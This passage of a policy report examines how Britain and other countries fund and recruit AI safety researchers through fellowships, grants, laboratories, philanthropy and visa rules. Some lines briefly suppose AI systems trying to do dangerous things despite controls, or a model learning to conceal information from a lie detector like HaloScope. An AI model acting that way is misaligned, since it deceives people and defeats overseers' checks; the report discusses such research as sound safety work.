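| Conversion scholarship | About a year, full time | £10,000 award |
| Spärck scholarship | One year | About £46,000 |
| ERA fellowship | Ten weeks | £10,000 stipend, plus running costs |
| MATS fellowship | About three months | About £20,000 for stipend and computing, plus running costs |
| Doctoral centre | Four years | £130,000 to £195,000 of public money |

Suppose a fellowship costs £50,000, including housing, staff and extensions. If 80% of fellows go on to work in safety, the cost is £62,500 for each fellow who does, less than half the lowest estimate for a doctoral student. If half of those fellows would have worked in safety anyway, the cost for each additional person doubles to £125,000 and most of the advantage disappears. A fair comparison would apply the same discount to doctoral students, but British centres have not published enough data on their graduates' jobs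 to make that possible.

The price of a fellowship also leaves out earlier training. Many MATS fellows arrive with a master's degree or are partway through a doctorate, often at public expense. A fellow who has already completed a £130,000 doctorate has cost £180,000 in total, so the fellowship is not a cheaper substitute for her doctorate. The price also leaves out some of the cost of mentors. Many hold doctorates, and AI companies pay the salaries of some of the most sought-after. If a government tried to multiply the number of fellows by ten, it would probably run out of good mentors long before funding became the limit.

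The claim is strongest for people who already have the technical skills and need a subject, a supervisor and a first result. A physicist or software engineer can learn within months whether she is good at safety research, and a charity can change its topics twice a year as AI changes. The claim is weakest for work that depends on long experience, such as judging whether a developer's whole case for releasing a model is sound. Three months is also too short to learn much from a failed project, and learning from failure is a large part of a doctorate.

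A government can fund both doctoral training and short fellowships. A ten-week safety fellowship would count towards the outside experience that UKRI's doctoral centres must already offer. At ERA's rate, stipends for all 60 students at York's safety centre would cost £600,000. Making the same offer to students at the nine centres that apply AI to particular fields or study its wider effects would probably bring more new people into safety, because York's students already work on it.

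## Research grants and fellowships for safety work

A research grant can get people working on AI safety within months. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened Britain's largest safety scheme, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025 and announced 60 awards less than seven months later. Grants like these fund work on questions the government wants answered, while fellowships and chairs leave much of the choice of topic to the holder.

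### How a grant builds expertise

The Alignment Project has £27 million for 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. Suppose a professor wins that sum for two years and hires two postdoctoral researchers, who each cost £70,000 a year to employ. That would take £280,000, and the remaining £170,000 might pay for some of the professor's time, part of a student's stipend, travel and overheads. Besides any papers, the grant would give two researchers two years' full-time experience in alignment and prepare the professor to supervise others in it. Enough such grants could supply the supervisors for a doctoral centre in alignment.

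Grants also draw established scientists into alignment research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes two examples. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and will apply this work to AI systems that can be built to remember or forget. Eva Silverstein, a Stanford physicist best known for string theory, is working with Surya Ganguli on a training method whose results should be easier to predict. UK AISI invited applications from people "just beginning to explore" alignment, but this was aimed mainly at experts in other subjects. It told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field.

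Grants can also supply computing power. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing and credits for using commercial AI models. UKRI promised a new AI laboratory 3 million hours over 18 months on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. That equals about 230 GPUs running continuously, which is a lot for a university group, although AI companies train their largest models on tens of thousands.

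The terms of a grant can limit how many new researchers it brings into safety work. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute would not pay for training, because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. It would fund doctoral students only for the part of their doctorate that fell within the project. It recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for others. It also wanted work to start about two weeks after signing. One applicant objected that this left no time to recruit anyone, and UK AISI replied that teams could build recruitment into their timetables. Even so, a six-month grant will mostly pay people who are already on the team. These terms suit a government that wants answers quickly, but one that wants more researchers should offer at least two years of funding and pay for training.

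### Funding a person

The largest British awards to individuals are the Turing AI Global Fellowships, for researchers who have lived outside the UK for at least two years. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that handled the doctoral centres, offered up to five people as much as £4.5 million each over five years. Much of the money pays for the team that each fellow must build. Fellows must also move to Britain and spend at least half their working time on the fellowship. UKRI has named three fellows so far.

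Each university chose at most two candidates before EPSRC sent the proposals for peer review. According to EPSRC's *Turing AI Global Fellowships*, a university could take part only if it was leading at least £25 million of current AI research. This rule gives new fellows plenty of colleagues, but it excludes smaller universities even if they have excellent safety groups. Fellows must advance AI and "embed" trustworthy AI in their work. They may study safety but do not have to, so counting these fellowships as safety spending requires looking at each project.

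Canada combines the two kinds of grant. Its AI chairs fund people, and CIFAR runs a research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute that funds projects. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that CIFAR put C$1 million into the Alignment Project for four Canadian projects, which will each receive up to C$165,000 a year. Two of the four went to Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, statisticians in Alberta who already held AI chairs (Amii, 2026). The chair helps keep an expert in the country, and the project grant gives the expert a reason to spend some time on alignment. This costs little because the project grant does not have to fund the expert's whole career.

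Funding people rather than projects lets good researchers abandon a question when a better one appears, which in AI can happen within a year. But they may also move to whatever helps their careers most, which may be making AI more capable. A project grant keeps the money on the subject but is less flexible. For example, UK AISI ends an Alignment Project grant agreement if the lead researcher changes university.

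### The AI Security Institute's three schemes

UK AISI's first scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, funds research on harm that could arise as banks, hospitals and power grids come to depend on AI. Its total budget is £8.5 million (Werner, 2024). According to UK AISI, more than 150 outside reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82, and a panel chose 20. Each project could receive up to £200,000, so these awards used at most £4 million.

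In March 2025 the institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on subjects such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, proposals had to be for research that would not happen without the money. This condition, known as additionality, is sensible, but officials can hardly check it, because only applicants know what they would do without the grant and they have a reason to say they need it.

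The Alignment Project is much larger. Applicants had to address how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, how to build systems that do not try to, or both. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7% of the total.

Its selection method is worth copying. Each shortlisted team worked for three or four weeks with a "research sponsor" from the institute, who helped improve the team's plan and budget. An economist who had never worked on AI could therefore get expert advice before the final decision. The sponsors had no vote in that decision, since they might favour proposals they had helped write. But the roughly 700 teams rejected at the first stage received no individual feedback, and many of them were presumably the newcomers the institute hoped to attract.

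In February 2026 UK AISI promised another funding round for the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. Part of the reason may be that Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and other members of the team that ran the project had left to found Resolution, a non-profit research organisation with its main office in Berkeley.

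A scheme meant to bring people into a field is less effective if it stops after one round. A mathematician who moves into alignment gives up years of progress in her old subject, and she will hesitate if there may never be another call for proposals. A single round is more likely to attract people who can treat alignment as a side project.

### UKRI's two laboratories

UKRI's largest recent AI grants go to teams. On 23 June 2026 it announced two laboratories that will share up to £60 million over six years. SOFAIR, led by University College London, will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. BOLD, led by Oxford, will look for new ways for AI to learn without vast central computing. UKRI had planned to fund a single laboratory with £40 million, so each may receive £10 million less than a single winner would have.

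Each laboratory gets about £8 million at first. The other £44 million or so depends on an assessment in autumn 2026, according to UKRI. EPSRC had aimed to confirm the outcome by the start of February 2027. Reviewers can judge little more than plans and recruitment at such an early stage. South Korea, by contrast, planned to review its AI graduate schools after five years.

UKRI reserved £2 million for at least ten doctoral students in each laboratory, or up to £200,000 per student, which is close to the highest estimate for a doctoral centre. The University of Oxford plans to recruit 18 PhD students and 12 fellows in BOLD's first phase. If the £2 million covered all 18 students, each would get about £111,000, only slightly more than four years of stipends and fees.

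EPSRC's original call, *Fundamental AI Research Lab (Grant)*, allowed up to half the students to come from abroad, compared with 30% at the doctoral centres. It also required the laboratory to employ the equivalent of at least six full-time postdoctoral researchers to help train the students. The doctoral centres might have benefited from a similar rule, because UKRI does not pay for supervisors' time in either scheme.

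Neither laboratory focuses mainly on safety. Jakob Foerster, who leads BOLD, wants AI that is "better aligned with human needs", and some of the research may well make systems more reliable. But a new kind of AI can make existing safety tests and interpretability methods obsolete, and a developer cannot recall an open-source model once people have downloaded it. UKRI could reserve 5% of the unreleased money, about £2.2 million, for independent researchers to test what the laboratories build.

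### An American project from call to result

The Alignment Project's grants are too recent to have produced many results, but the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started earlier. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years for about 18 projects on systems with a component that learns from data, such as the software that lets a car recognise pedestrians. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

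NSF defined safety research more strictly than UKRI has. Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold and show how they would check it. NSF ruled out work that made a system safer only by making it more accurate. It also ruled out defence against attackers, which UK AISI welcomes. Larger projects had to include experiments on a real system.

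The agency published the call on 27 February 2023, closed the first round on 26 May and announced $10.9 million of awards on 31 October. ExecutiveGov counted 11 projects, including one on "safety-aware" machine learning. Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, leads that project, which is about models that detect when they are likely to be wrong.

One result was HaloScope, a method for detecting false statements by language models, which Li published in 2024 with Xuefeng Du, a doctoral student in her group, and Chaowei Xiao. Building such a detector usually requires people to label thousands of answers as true or false. Li's team instead used unlabelled answers of the kind a model produces in everyday use. They examined the numbers inside the model as it wrote each answer and found a pattern that tended to separate suspect answers from the rest. They used this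 pattern to guess the labels, then trained a detector on the guesses.

The researchers tested HaloScope on questions that invite common misconceptions. Given one true and one false answer, the detector rated the false one as more suspect about 79% of the time, compared with 81% for a detector trained on correct labels instead of guessed ones. The test used a small language model from 2023, and the method might work less well on a model that had learned to conceal information.

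The grant's effect is harder to judge, because the team might have done the work without it. Du had already joined the group when NSF made the award, and the paper also credits research offices of the US Air Force and Navy. Du has since become an assistant professor in Singapore, where he can train more researchers, though not for the United States.

NSF held a second round in January 2024 and has since archived the programme. Its newer scheme with the military's research agency, AI Forge, is expected to offer universities about $750,000 to $3 million per project, according to Granted AI, a website for grant applicants. Universities would have to share their results as open source, which would help other safety researchers. But projects would last at most a year, which is too short to train a doctoral student.

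| Scheme | Funds | Must be about safety? | Total | Awards | Largest award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | Question | Yes | £8.5 million | 20 so far | £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | Question | Yes | £5 million | At least 25 if fully spent | £200,000 |
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | Question | Yes | £27 million | 60 | Usually up to £1 million |
| CIFAR's part of the Alignment Project (Canada) | Question | Yes | C$1 million | 4 | C$165,000 a year |
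| Turing AI Global Fellowships (UK) | Person | No | Up to £22.5 million | Up to 5 planned | £4.5 million |
| UKRI laboratories (UK) | Team | No | Up to £60 million | 2 | About £30 million |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | Question | Yes | $20 million | About 18 planned | $1.5 million |

### Money from companies and philanthropies

OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total and enough for 12 average awards. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also support it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outsiders should explore ideas that do not fit any company's plans, because today's main methods may stop working as AI advances. It also acknowledges that companies have no advantage in many kinds of useful research. These are good reasons for a company to pay for outside research and to let others choose which work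 to fund.

OpenAI stated that its money did not influence the selection. The timing supports this, since UK AISI had already reviewed the proposals and could fund more of them. In a later round, applicants would know from the start who was paying. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. A company could therefore decline to fund a project that might embarrass it without pressuring the panel. The project would then need funding from a government or charity.

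Company funding can also steer research through the tools it pays for. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's product for adapting AI models. The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. They help groups that lack computing power, but they will also favour research that Tinker makes easy. Public funders can offset this effect by giving cash or computing time that researchers can use on any model.

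NSF's safeguards were the clearest. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, and a related foundation, Good Ventures, helped fund its scheme. NSF barred employees of both from taking any part in a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. It also prohibited universities from volunteering their own money, so a rich partner could not improve a bid. UKRI, by contrast, rewards bids that bring in extra money.

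UK AISI has weaker rules on publication. It told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the funder and the project. Researchers need to know before they start that they can publish any serious flaw they find in a funder's model. The government could guarantee this right at no cost, with a short delay for results that could help attackers.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists an advisory board that includes Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants; a scientist at Google DeepMind; and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. UK AISI promised to consider conflicts from the first stage, and these advisers may have had no part in the decisions that concerned them. A published list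 of who stepped aside from which decision would show whether that was the case.

A philanthropic donor can influence more research spending than it contributes. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million of the $20 million for a programme on a subject it already considered important. If NSF would not otherwise have run the programme, that $5 million led to $20 million of safety research, mostly at public expense. The donor helped decide what the public paid for, though taxpayers may also have gained because the subject was neglected.

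Coefficient Giving has since given Resolution $160 million, more than four times the budget of the Alignment Project. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides this into $108 million at the start and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company, partly because they "might need to yell" if they found alignment was harder than expected. They also thought most safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches.

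Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at the start, and MATS also depends heavily on it. If Coefficient Giving's staff misjudge which research is promising, much of the field will share the mistake. Public grants are valuable partly because different people decide what to fund. They can also pay to train beginners, which Resolution does not plan to do. Resolution's founders admit that hiring experienced researchers may leave fewer people to mentor the next generation.

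### The safety share of public research money

Safety's share of AI research spending depends on what counts as safety research. In February 2024, UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations* announced £80 million for nine AI research hubs, £9.6 million for work on responsible AI, and £9 million for research with the United States. Work described as safe, responsible or trustworthy accounts for £18.6 million, or 19% of the total. Counting only safety research would exclude most of the responsible AI projects, one of which concerned museum visitors and colonial collections. The share would then be 9% at most, and probably lower, because some of the money for research with the United States was for using AI in science.

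UK AISI's three grant schemes total £40.5 million, about 2.5% of UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI over four years, or 2.2% without OpenAI's contribution. The total counts only schemes in which every project must be about safety, so it leaves out York's doctoral centre and any safety research by Turing fellows. Even the lower figure includes money from other companies and foreign governments. Adding the extra £120 million that the Treasury promised UK AISI in October 2026 would raise the share to about 10%, but that money is for the institute itself. The periods also don't match exactly, so these percentages are only rough.

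The American share was smaller. NSF has said it spends over $700 million a year on AI, so the $10 million a year for safe learning-enabled systems, including donors' money, was less than 1.5% of the total. *NSF Announces $100M for AI Research Institutes* (Griffin, 2026) reports that in July 2025 NSF and two companies announced $100 million for five institutes, each to receive about $4 million a year for four or five years. An institute funded for five years would receive about $20 million, as much as the whole safety programme.

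A larger share would help only if there were enough good projects to fund. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of the proposals it shortlisted. Funding all of them at the average award would have cost about £18 million, just over 1% of UKRI's planned spending on AI. The reviewers doubtless had good reasons to reject some, and Resolution's founders say the field is short of experienced researchers to lead new teams. That shortage is an argument for longer grants with money for junior staff, since today's postdoctoral researchers are the most likely to lead teams in five years.

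## Visas and relocation money

A country with too few people to lead safety teams can also recruit from abroad. Britain's main route for this is the Global Talent visa, which replaced an older visa for exceptional talent in February 2020. Whether visa holders stay depends on other immigration rules, and ministers changed several of those in autumn 2026.

### How the Global Talent visa works

Most applicants for the UK's Global Talent visa first need an endorsement. A body that the Home Office recognises, such as the Royal Society for scientists, judges whether the applicant is a leader or potential leader in their field. The Home Office's *Global Talent caseworker guidance* (2025) lists fields from engineering and medicine to fashion design. It does not list AI or AI safety as separate fields, so a safety researcher has to qualify as a scientist or as a specialist in digital technology.

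Researchers can get endorsed through a fast track if they have an eligible academic post or an individual fellowship, or if they work on a grant from an approved funder. Everyone else has to submit their work for peer review. These rules suit professors and postdoctoral researchers much better than they suit someone who learned safety research on a three-month fellowship and published the results on a website, although that person may be just as useful to a testing laboratory.

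Visa holders can work for any employer, start a company or live on a grant. They do not need a job offer or a minimum salary, and can stay for up to five years before renewing. This freedom is valuable in AI safety, where many people work independently between short grants and have no employer to sponsor them.

In September 2025, applicants paid a £766 fee and a health surcharge of £1,035, according to City AM's *Startups tell Labour to snatch talent ‘displaced’ by Trump’s H-1B fee*. Applicants pay the surcharge upfront for every year of the visa, so a single person coming for five years needed £5,941 before arriving, and a couple needed nearly £12,000. A company can easily pay this for a new employee, but it may be more than a year's income for a researcher finishing a doctorate in Nairobi or Delhi.

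Global Talent visa holders have been able to apply for settlement, the right to live in Britain permanently, after three or five years, and most researchers qualify after three. Since April 2025, only time as the main applicant on a work visa counts, according to Lewis Silkin's *Changes announced to the Global Talent route* (2025). If a researcher comes to Britain as her husband's dependant and gets her own Global Talent visa two years later, those two years don't count.

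The Home Office issued 6,655 Global Talent visas in 2025, and numbers had not risen despite ministers' attention, according to Times Higher Education's *UK talent visas stagnate as MAC review gets under way* (2026). NCUB, which represents universities and businesses that work together, told the government's migration advisers that uptake was low and that the route overlapped with the Skilled Worker visa. It wanted the government to actively recruit research leaders instead of waiting for them to apply.

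### Opening the route to companies

In August 2026 the government let more than 100 research companies, including AstraZeneca and Jaguar Land Rover, host researchers on Global Talent visas (Ingham, 2026, *More than 100 companies added to Global Talent visa host list*). The Electronic Immigration Network explained that the change widened UKRI's existing "endorsed funder" pathway, in which researchers qualify because an approved funder has already assessed the work they will do.

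Relying on a funder's judgement saves time because a panel that has just awarded a grant knows more about the project than a visa official could. But the pathway's older rules required a grant of at least £30,000 lasting at least two years, and a contract with at least two years left. Only the longest Alignment Project grants would meet a two-year minimum. A government that wants foreign researchers to join such projects could lengthen the grants or reduce the minimum.

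Adding a drug company or a carmaker to the list makes sense for growth because it employs many scientists. Organisations that test AI models independently are often small non-profits with a few dozen staff. UKRI could approve some of them as hosts, which would cost almost nothing and would be Britain's closest equivalent to a visa route for safety expertise.

### The relocation money of 2023 and what followed

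The October 2023 skills package promised £1 million for relocation and a visa scheme for early-career AI researchers. Ministers do not seem to have published how many people came through either scheme, or what they did afterwards. At September 2025 fees, £1 million would have covered five-year visas for 168 single people or 84 couples, with nothing left for flights or a deposit on a flat. Even if it worked perfectly, the relocation scheme was too small to show up in national figures. But the government could have learned from it simply by asking each recipient whether they would have come without the money.

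The government has since moved to much larger sums for far fewer people. The law firm Wiggin lists a £54 million Global Talent Fund and a Global Talent Taskforce, which offers leading researchers and entrepreneurs personal help with moving. When ministers launched the fund in June 2025, they expected it to bring 60 to 80 researchers to 12 universities and institutes over five years, or £675,000 to £900,000 each. Most of that pays for research and for the team that comes with the researcher, so the fund is more like a Turing fellowship than a relocation grant.

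The two approaches reach different people. A professor with an offer from Cambridge will rarely turn it down over a £6,000 visa bill, though she may if she would have no laboratory. A 25-year-old with a place at a safety organisation and no savings is unlikely to need a laboratory but may be unable to pay for the visa. Britain now spends heavily on attracting established researchers and has no comparable national scheme for people starting out in AI safety.

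### What the Migration Advisory Committee found

The best evidence on the Global Talent visa comes from the Migration Advisory Committee (MAC), a group of independent experts who advise the Home Office. The MAC started its review of talent routes on its own initiative. In *Letter to the Home Secretary on the MAC's review into talent routes*, the committee's chair, Bell (2026), wrote that the review would examine how well the system admits talented people, what they do once they arrive and what they are worth to the country. Bell also asked for the Home Office's data. The MAC's *Call for evidence on the Global Talent and Innovator Founder routes* invited anyone to respond, and the committee planned interviews and round tables with some respondents.

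The Migration Advisory Committee's *Talent routes review*, published on 17 November 2026, estimated how much more people who came on the Global Talent route in 2022/23 would pay in tax over their lives than they would cost the state. The estimate was about £420,000 per person, or £2.2 billion in total, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Migration Advisory Committee recommends abolishing Innovator Founder visa over poor business performance*. Dividing the total by the per-person figure gives about 5,200 people, some of whom may be partners and children.

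Contributions vary widely around the average. The committee expects the bottom fifth to cost the state money over their lifetimes, so the other four-fifths must contribute more than £525,000 each on average. Between 8% and 21% of main applicants earned less than £12,571 in their second year, roughly the level at which people start to pay income tax. The range is wide because some people had no recorded earnings. They may have left Britain, never come, or had income that the records missed. Low pay was common in the creative industries but was not confined to them.

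Low earnings in one early year are a poor guide to an AI researcher's worth. Someone founding a company in her second year may pay herself nothing, and a researcher living on savings between grants would look the same in the records as one who had given up. But officials should take the committee's point seriously. Endorsing bodies choose people for their promise, and if a fifth of those people barely earn anything, some of the choices were probably wrong.

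The £420,000 is also an average for everyone on the route, so it overstates the gain from having the route if some holders would have come on another visa. Employment rates were high, and after the committee allowed for differences between industries, average earnings were similar to those on the Skilled Worker visa. That similarity, and the overlap NCUB complained of, suggest that many holders could have come on that visa instead. If half would have done so, the Global Talent visa is responsible for about £1.1 billion of the £2.2 billion. A lifetime forecast based on a few years of earnings is uncertain, and more so for people whose work may soon change what researchers are paid.

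These headline figures combine academics, who are the largest group, with artists and technology workers. AI specialists in companies probably contribute far more than £420,000 because they earn more, while safety researchers at universities probably contribute less. A fiscal estimate would therefore favour an engineer who builds a model over a researcher who finds its flaws. It is a reasonable measure for a growth programme but a poor one for a safety programme, because tax payments don't reflect the benefit of finding a flaw before release.

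The committee concluded that the Global Talent route was largely meeting its objectives and recommended only "small tweaks", with low earners as a main concern. It was much harsher about the Innovator Founder visa, for people who want to start a business. It recommended abolishing that visa, or else making it far more selective:

- Founders would wait five years for settlement instead of three, which would allow more time to see how the business does.
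- Officials would use stricter measures of business success.
- The bodies that endorse founders could sell support services only to people whom another body had endorsed.
- Interviews would remain, and so would the requirement that the business be innovative, unless an equally strict test replaced it.

This finding bears on Matt Clifford's argument that a single recruit might found the next DeepMind and repay the whole cost of recruiting. A few founders on the route did very well, but the committee judged that their success did not make up for the poor results of the majority. Endorsing bodies said they could not have predicted many of the successes from the applications. Relying on rare winners works only if there is a way to spot them or there are enough of them to cover the losses, and this route had neither. Established researchers are easier to judge because others can read their published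 work.

### Settlement reform and the October budget

On 2 November 2026, two weeks before the committee's report, the government confirmed a plan that will make Britain less attractive to many of the same people. Most migrants on work visas can now apply to settle after five years, but under the Home Office's *A Fairer Pathway to Settlement* (2026), the normal wait will be ten years, with shorter waits for people who contribute more.

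For researchers, the contribution that counts towards settlement will mostly be pay. Salmon (2026) explains in *How earned settlement will affect UK research* that people earning more than £125,000 can settle after three years. So can a "highest talent group", which the Home Office has put off defining until after the Migration Advisory Committee's review. People who have earned at least £50,271 in three of the previous five years will wait five years. Many postdoctoral researchers and technicians earn less than that and will wait ten years, unless they belong to the highest talent group.

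Suppose two people arrive in London in the same month on Skilled Worker visas. One earns £130,000 making a company's chatbot more capable and can settle in three years. The other earns £42,000 at a university, studying whether chatbots deceive their users, and must wait ten years. The five years added to the old wait will cost her another £5,175 in health surcharges alone, at the 2025 rate. She can cut the wait to three years by moving to the company. The rules therefore give researchers an incentive to leave public-interest work for product teams, though the Home Office surely did not intend this.

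The plan is milder than the November 2025 version. Ministers had considered assessing partners separately, so a researcher could have settled years before her husband. They dropped this after the consultation, and a partner who arrives with the main applicant can still settle at the same time. But the changes will also affect people who moved to Britain under the old rules. IFF Research's *Earned Settlement*, an analysis of more than 200,000 responses, found that 84% of individuals and 79% of organisations disagreed with the proposals. Most of the individuals held visas and so had an interest in the result, but 77% of the British citizens who replied also disagreed.

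Overseas students have a particular grievance, because years spent studying have until now counted towards the ten years of lawful residence after which someone could settle. The Home Office has said that nobody will qualify on residence alone. A student who took a first degree and then a doctorate in Britain could have been within two or three years of settling. In Times Higher Education's *Years of studying ‘now feel meaningless’, overseas students say* (2026), some of those affected by the settlement changes predicted a "disastrous" effect on British research. They have a stake in the matter, but they include the sort of people whom UKRI's doctoral centres spend four years training.

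Uncertainty about the settlement rules also does harm. The chair of the Home Affairs Committee's *Routes to Settlement* (2026) inquiry complained on 18 November that the delay had left many people unable to make major decisions about their lives. *Earned Settlement* (2026), a letter from the House of Lords' Justice and Home Affairs Committee to the home secretary dated 3 December, was still asking when each change would take effect and how many people would qualify for faster settlement. A researcher choosing between London and Toronto that week could not have found out how long she would have to wait for settlement in the UK.

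The Treasury had moved in the other direction five days before the settlement announcement. In the budget of 28 October it promised "the most pro-business migration system in Europe" for highly skilled workers, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe's 'most pro-business migration system'*. From spring 2027, the minimum salary for a sponsored skilled worker will fall from the median wage for their occupation to the 25th percentile. The most highly skilled workers will have up to six months to find a new job if they lose their sponsor.

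The budget also widened the High Potential Individual visa, a route for recent graduates of leading foreign universities, from roughly the top 100 institutions to the top 150. Applicants don't need a job offer, so the visa suits someone who wants to try safety research for a year or two, but it doesn't lead directly to settlement. Students who graduate from some British universities will keep the existing two years to look for work, which the government had planned to cut to 18 months from January 2027.

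Together, the changes make it easier to enter Britain but harder for people on ordinary research salaries to stay permanently. On balance, they may help programmes that need an expert for two years, but they have probably hurt programmes that recruit experts to build research groups over ten years.

Ministers defend tighter rules partly by arguing that employers will train more British workers. The economist Jonathan Portes told a parliamentary committee that the evidence for this is considerably weaker than the government suggests, while skilled migration brings substantial economic and fiscal benefits (*Written evidence submitted by Professor Jonathan Portes*). Work visa grants had already fallen 62% from their peak by mid-2026. The training argument looks especially weak in AI research, because a doctorate takes four years and needs a supervisor, who is often from abroad.

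### Routes in other countries

American employers mostly hire foreign specialists on the H-1B visa. Companies compete for 85,000 new visas a year, while universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the limit. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment for each new H-1B worker hired from abroad, initially for a year. Universities got no general exemption from the payment, which was more than a year's salary for a postdoctoral researcher earning $65,000. Officials later clarified that it did not apply to people already in the country who were changing from another visa, so a company could still hire a foreign student finishing a doctorate at Stanford without paying it.

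Leading researchers can avoid the H-1B. The O-1A visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no annual limit but requires an American employer or agent. The EB-1A grants permanent residence to people at the top of their field, who can apply for themselves. It is the closest American equivalent of the Global Talent visa, with the advantage that the holder can stay permanently from the first day. In his 2023 order, Biden had told officials to make such routes easier for AI specialists.

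Canada gives many skilled workers permanent residence on arrival, through a points system that favours young, educated applicants with strong language skills. In its November 2025 budget the government added C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad. That is up to C$1.7 million for each researcher, including laboratories and equipment. The government also promised a faster route for holders of American H-1B visas.

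China opened its K visa for young scientists and engineers on 1 October 2025. Applicants need a degree in science or technology from a well-known university, or a teaching or research post at one, but they don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer. Many Chinese graduates objected online because they were struggling to find work. It is too early to judge the visa's effect.

China has a longer record of persuading its own scientists to come home. The Young Thousand Talents programme, which began in 2010, offered researchers under 40 a payment of 500,000 yuan and up to 3 million yuan for research. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang found that the programme attracted very good young scientists but not the very best, who tended to stay abroad. After returning, recruits published more papers as leaders of their own groups than similar scientists who had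 stayed abroad, mainly because they had larger teams and more money. China has been much less successful at attracting researchers who have no family connection to the country, and better visas alone are unlikely to change that.

The European Union cannot issue a single talent visa, because its members control how many workers they admit. Most member states follow common EU rules for researchers, under which a university or institute signs an agreement with the person it wants to host. In May 2025 the European Commission added €500 million for 2025 to 2027 under the name "Choose Europe". Part of the money goes to larger grants for scientists who move from outside the Union.

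| Route | Job offer needed? | Fixed minimum salary? | Permanent residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Talent (UK) | No | No | After three or five years until now; new rules unfinished |
| High Potential Individual (UK) | No | No | Only after switching to another visa |
| Skilled Worker (UK) | Yes | Yes | After ten years for most people under the new plan |
| H-1B (US) | Yes | No, but the employer must pay the going rate | Separate application |
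| EB-1A (US) | No | No | From the start |
| Express Entry (Canada) | Often not | No | From the start |
| K visa (China) | No | None announced | No direct route announced |
| EU researcher permit | Agreement with a host institution | No common minimum | Usually after five years |

None of these routes selects for expertise in AI safety. Most governments could change this without passing a law, by telling assessors what good safety work looks like. But if safety work brought a faster visa, many applicants would soon relabel ordinary machine learning as AI safety.

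### How migrants respond to a change in the rules

In July 2023 Canada offered open work permits to people who held American H-1B visas, and within two days it received all 10,000 applications it would accept. But applying cost little and did not commit anyone to moving. An Indian engineer in Seattle whose right to stay depended on one employer might have wanted a Canadian permit only as a fallback in case the job ended.

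Companies also move jobs. Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, found that multinational companies hired an average of 0.4 more people abroad for each H-1B worker the United States refused them, and the most international companies hired 0.9. Much of the growth was in Canada, India and China. Britain may gain in the same way from American restrictions, since several of the largest AI companies already have offices in London. These jobs would bring expertise into the country, but the companies would decide what the experts work on.

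British start-ups saw the H-1B payment as an opportunity and urged ministers to recruit the people it displaced. At the time, ministers were reportedly considering dropping the Global Talent fee. The flat visa figures for 2025 cannot show whether the opportunity was real, because the payment applied only to the last three months of that year.

Delays in settlement seem to matter too. In a 2020 study of foreign graduates of American science PhD programmes, Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie found that long waits for permanent residence made some Chinese and Indian graduates more likely to leave. Those waits are often longer than ten years and have no fixed end, so the British reform may have a smaller effect. It will also affect people who have not yet moved and can choose another country.

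Visa rules are only part of how a country treats foreign researchers. In 2018 the American government began investigating scientists with links to China under the China Initiative. The visas of most Chinese scientists in the United States had not changed, but Yu Xie and colleagues found that these scientists had been returning to China in growing numbers, and that many who remained were afraid and had considered leaving.

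### Whether visas only move experts around

Critics say that talent visas move a fixed number of experts between countries. A minister who wants Britain to grow richer can accept this, but it is a serious objection to a safety programme, because the risks of advanced AI cross borders. If Britain recruits an alignment researcher from Berkeley, the move improves safety only if she does more useful work in London, for instance because she leaves a company's product team to test models for the government.

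The number of experts is less fixed than this suggests. In a 2023 paper, Ruchir Agarwal, Ina Ganguli and colleagues reported that teenage medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad who later moved to the United States were up to six times as productive in research as those who moved elsewhere, even after adjusting for ability at school. Some of the gap must reflect who gets into the best American departments. But many medallists from poorer countries could not afford to move, and the researchers estimated that removing such barriers could raise the scientific output of future groups by 42%. Britain's pilot scholarship for olympiad students rests on the same reasoning. However, most of the benefit came from moving to places with excellent colleagues and equipment, which a visa cannot supply.

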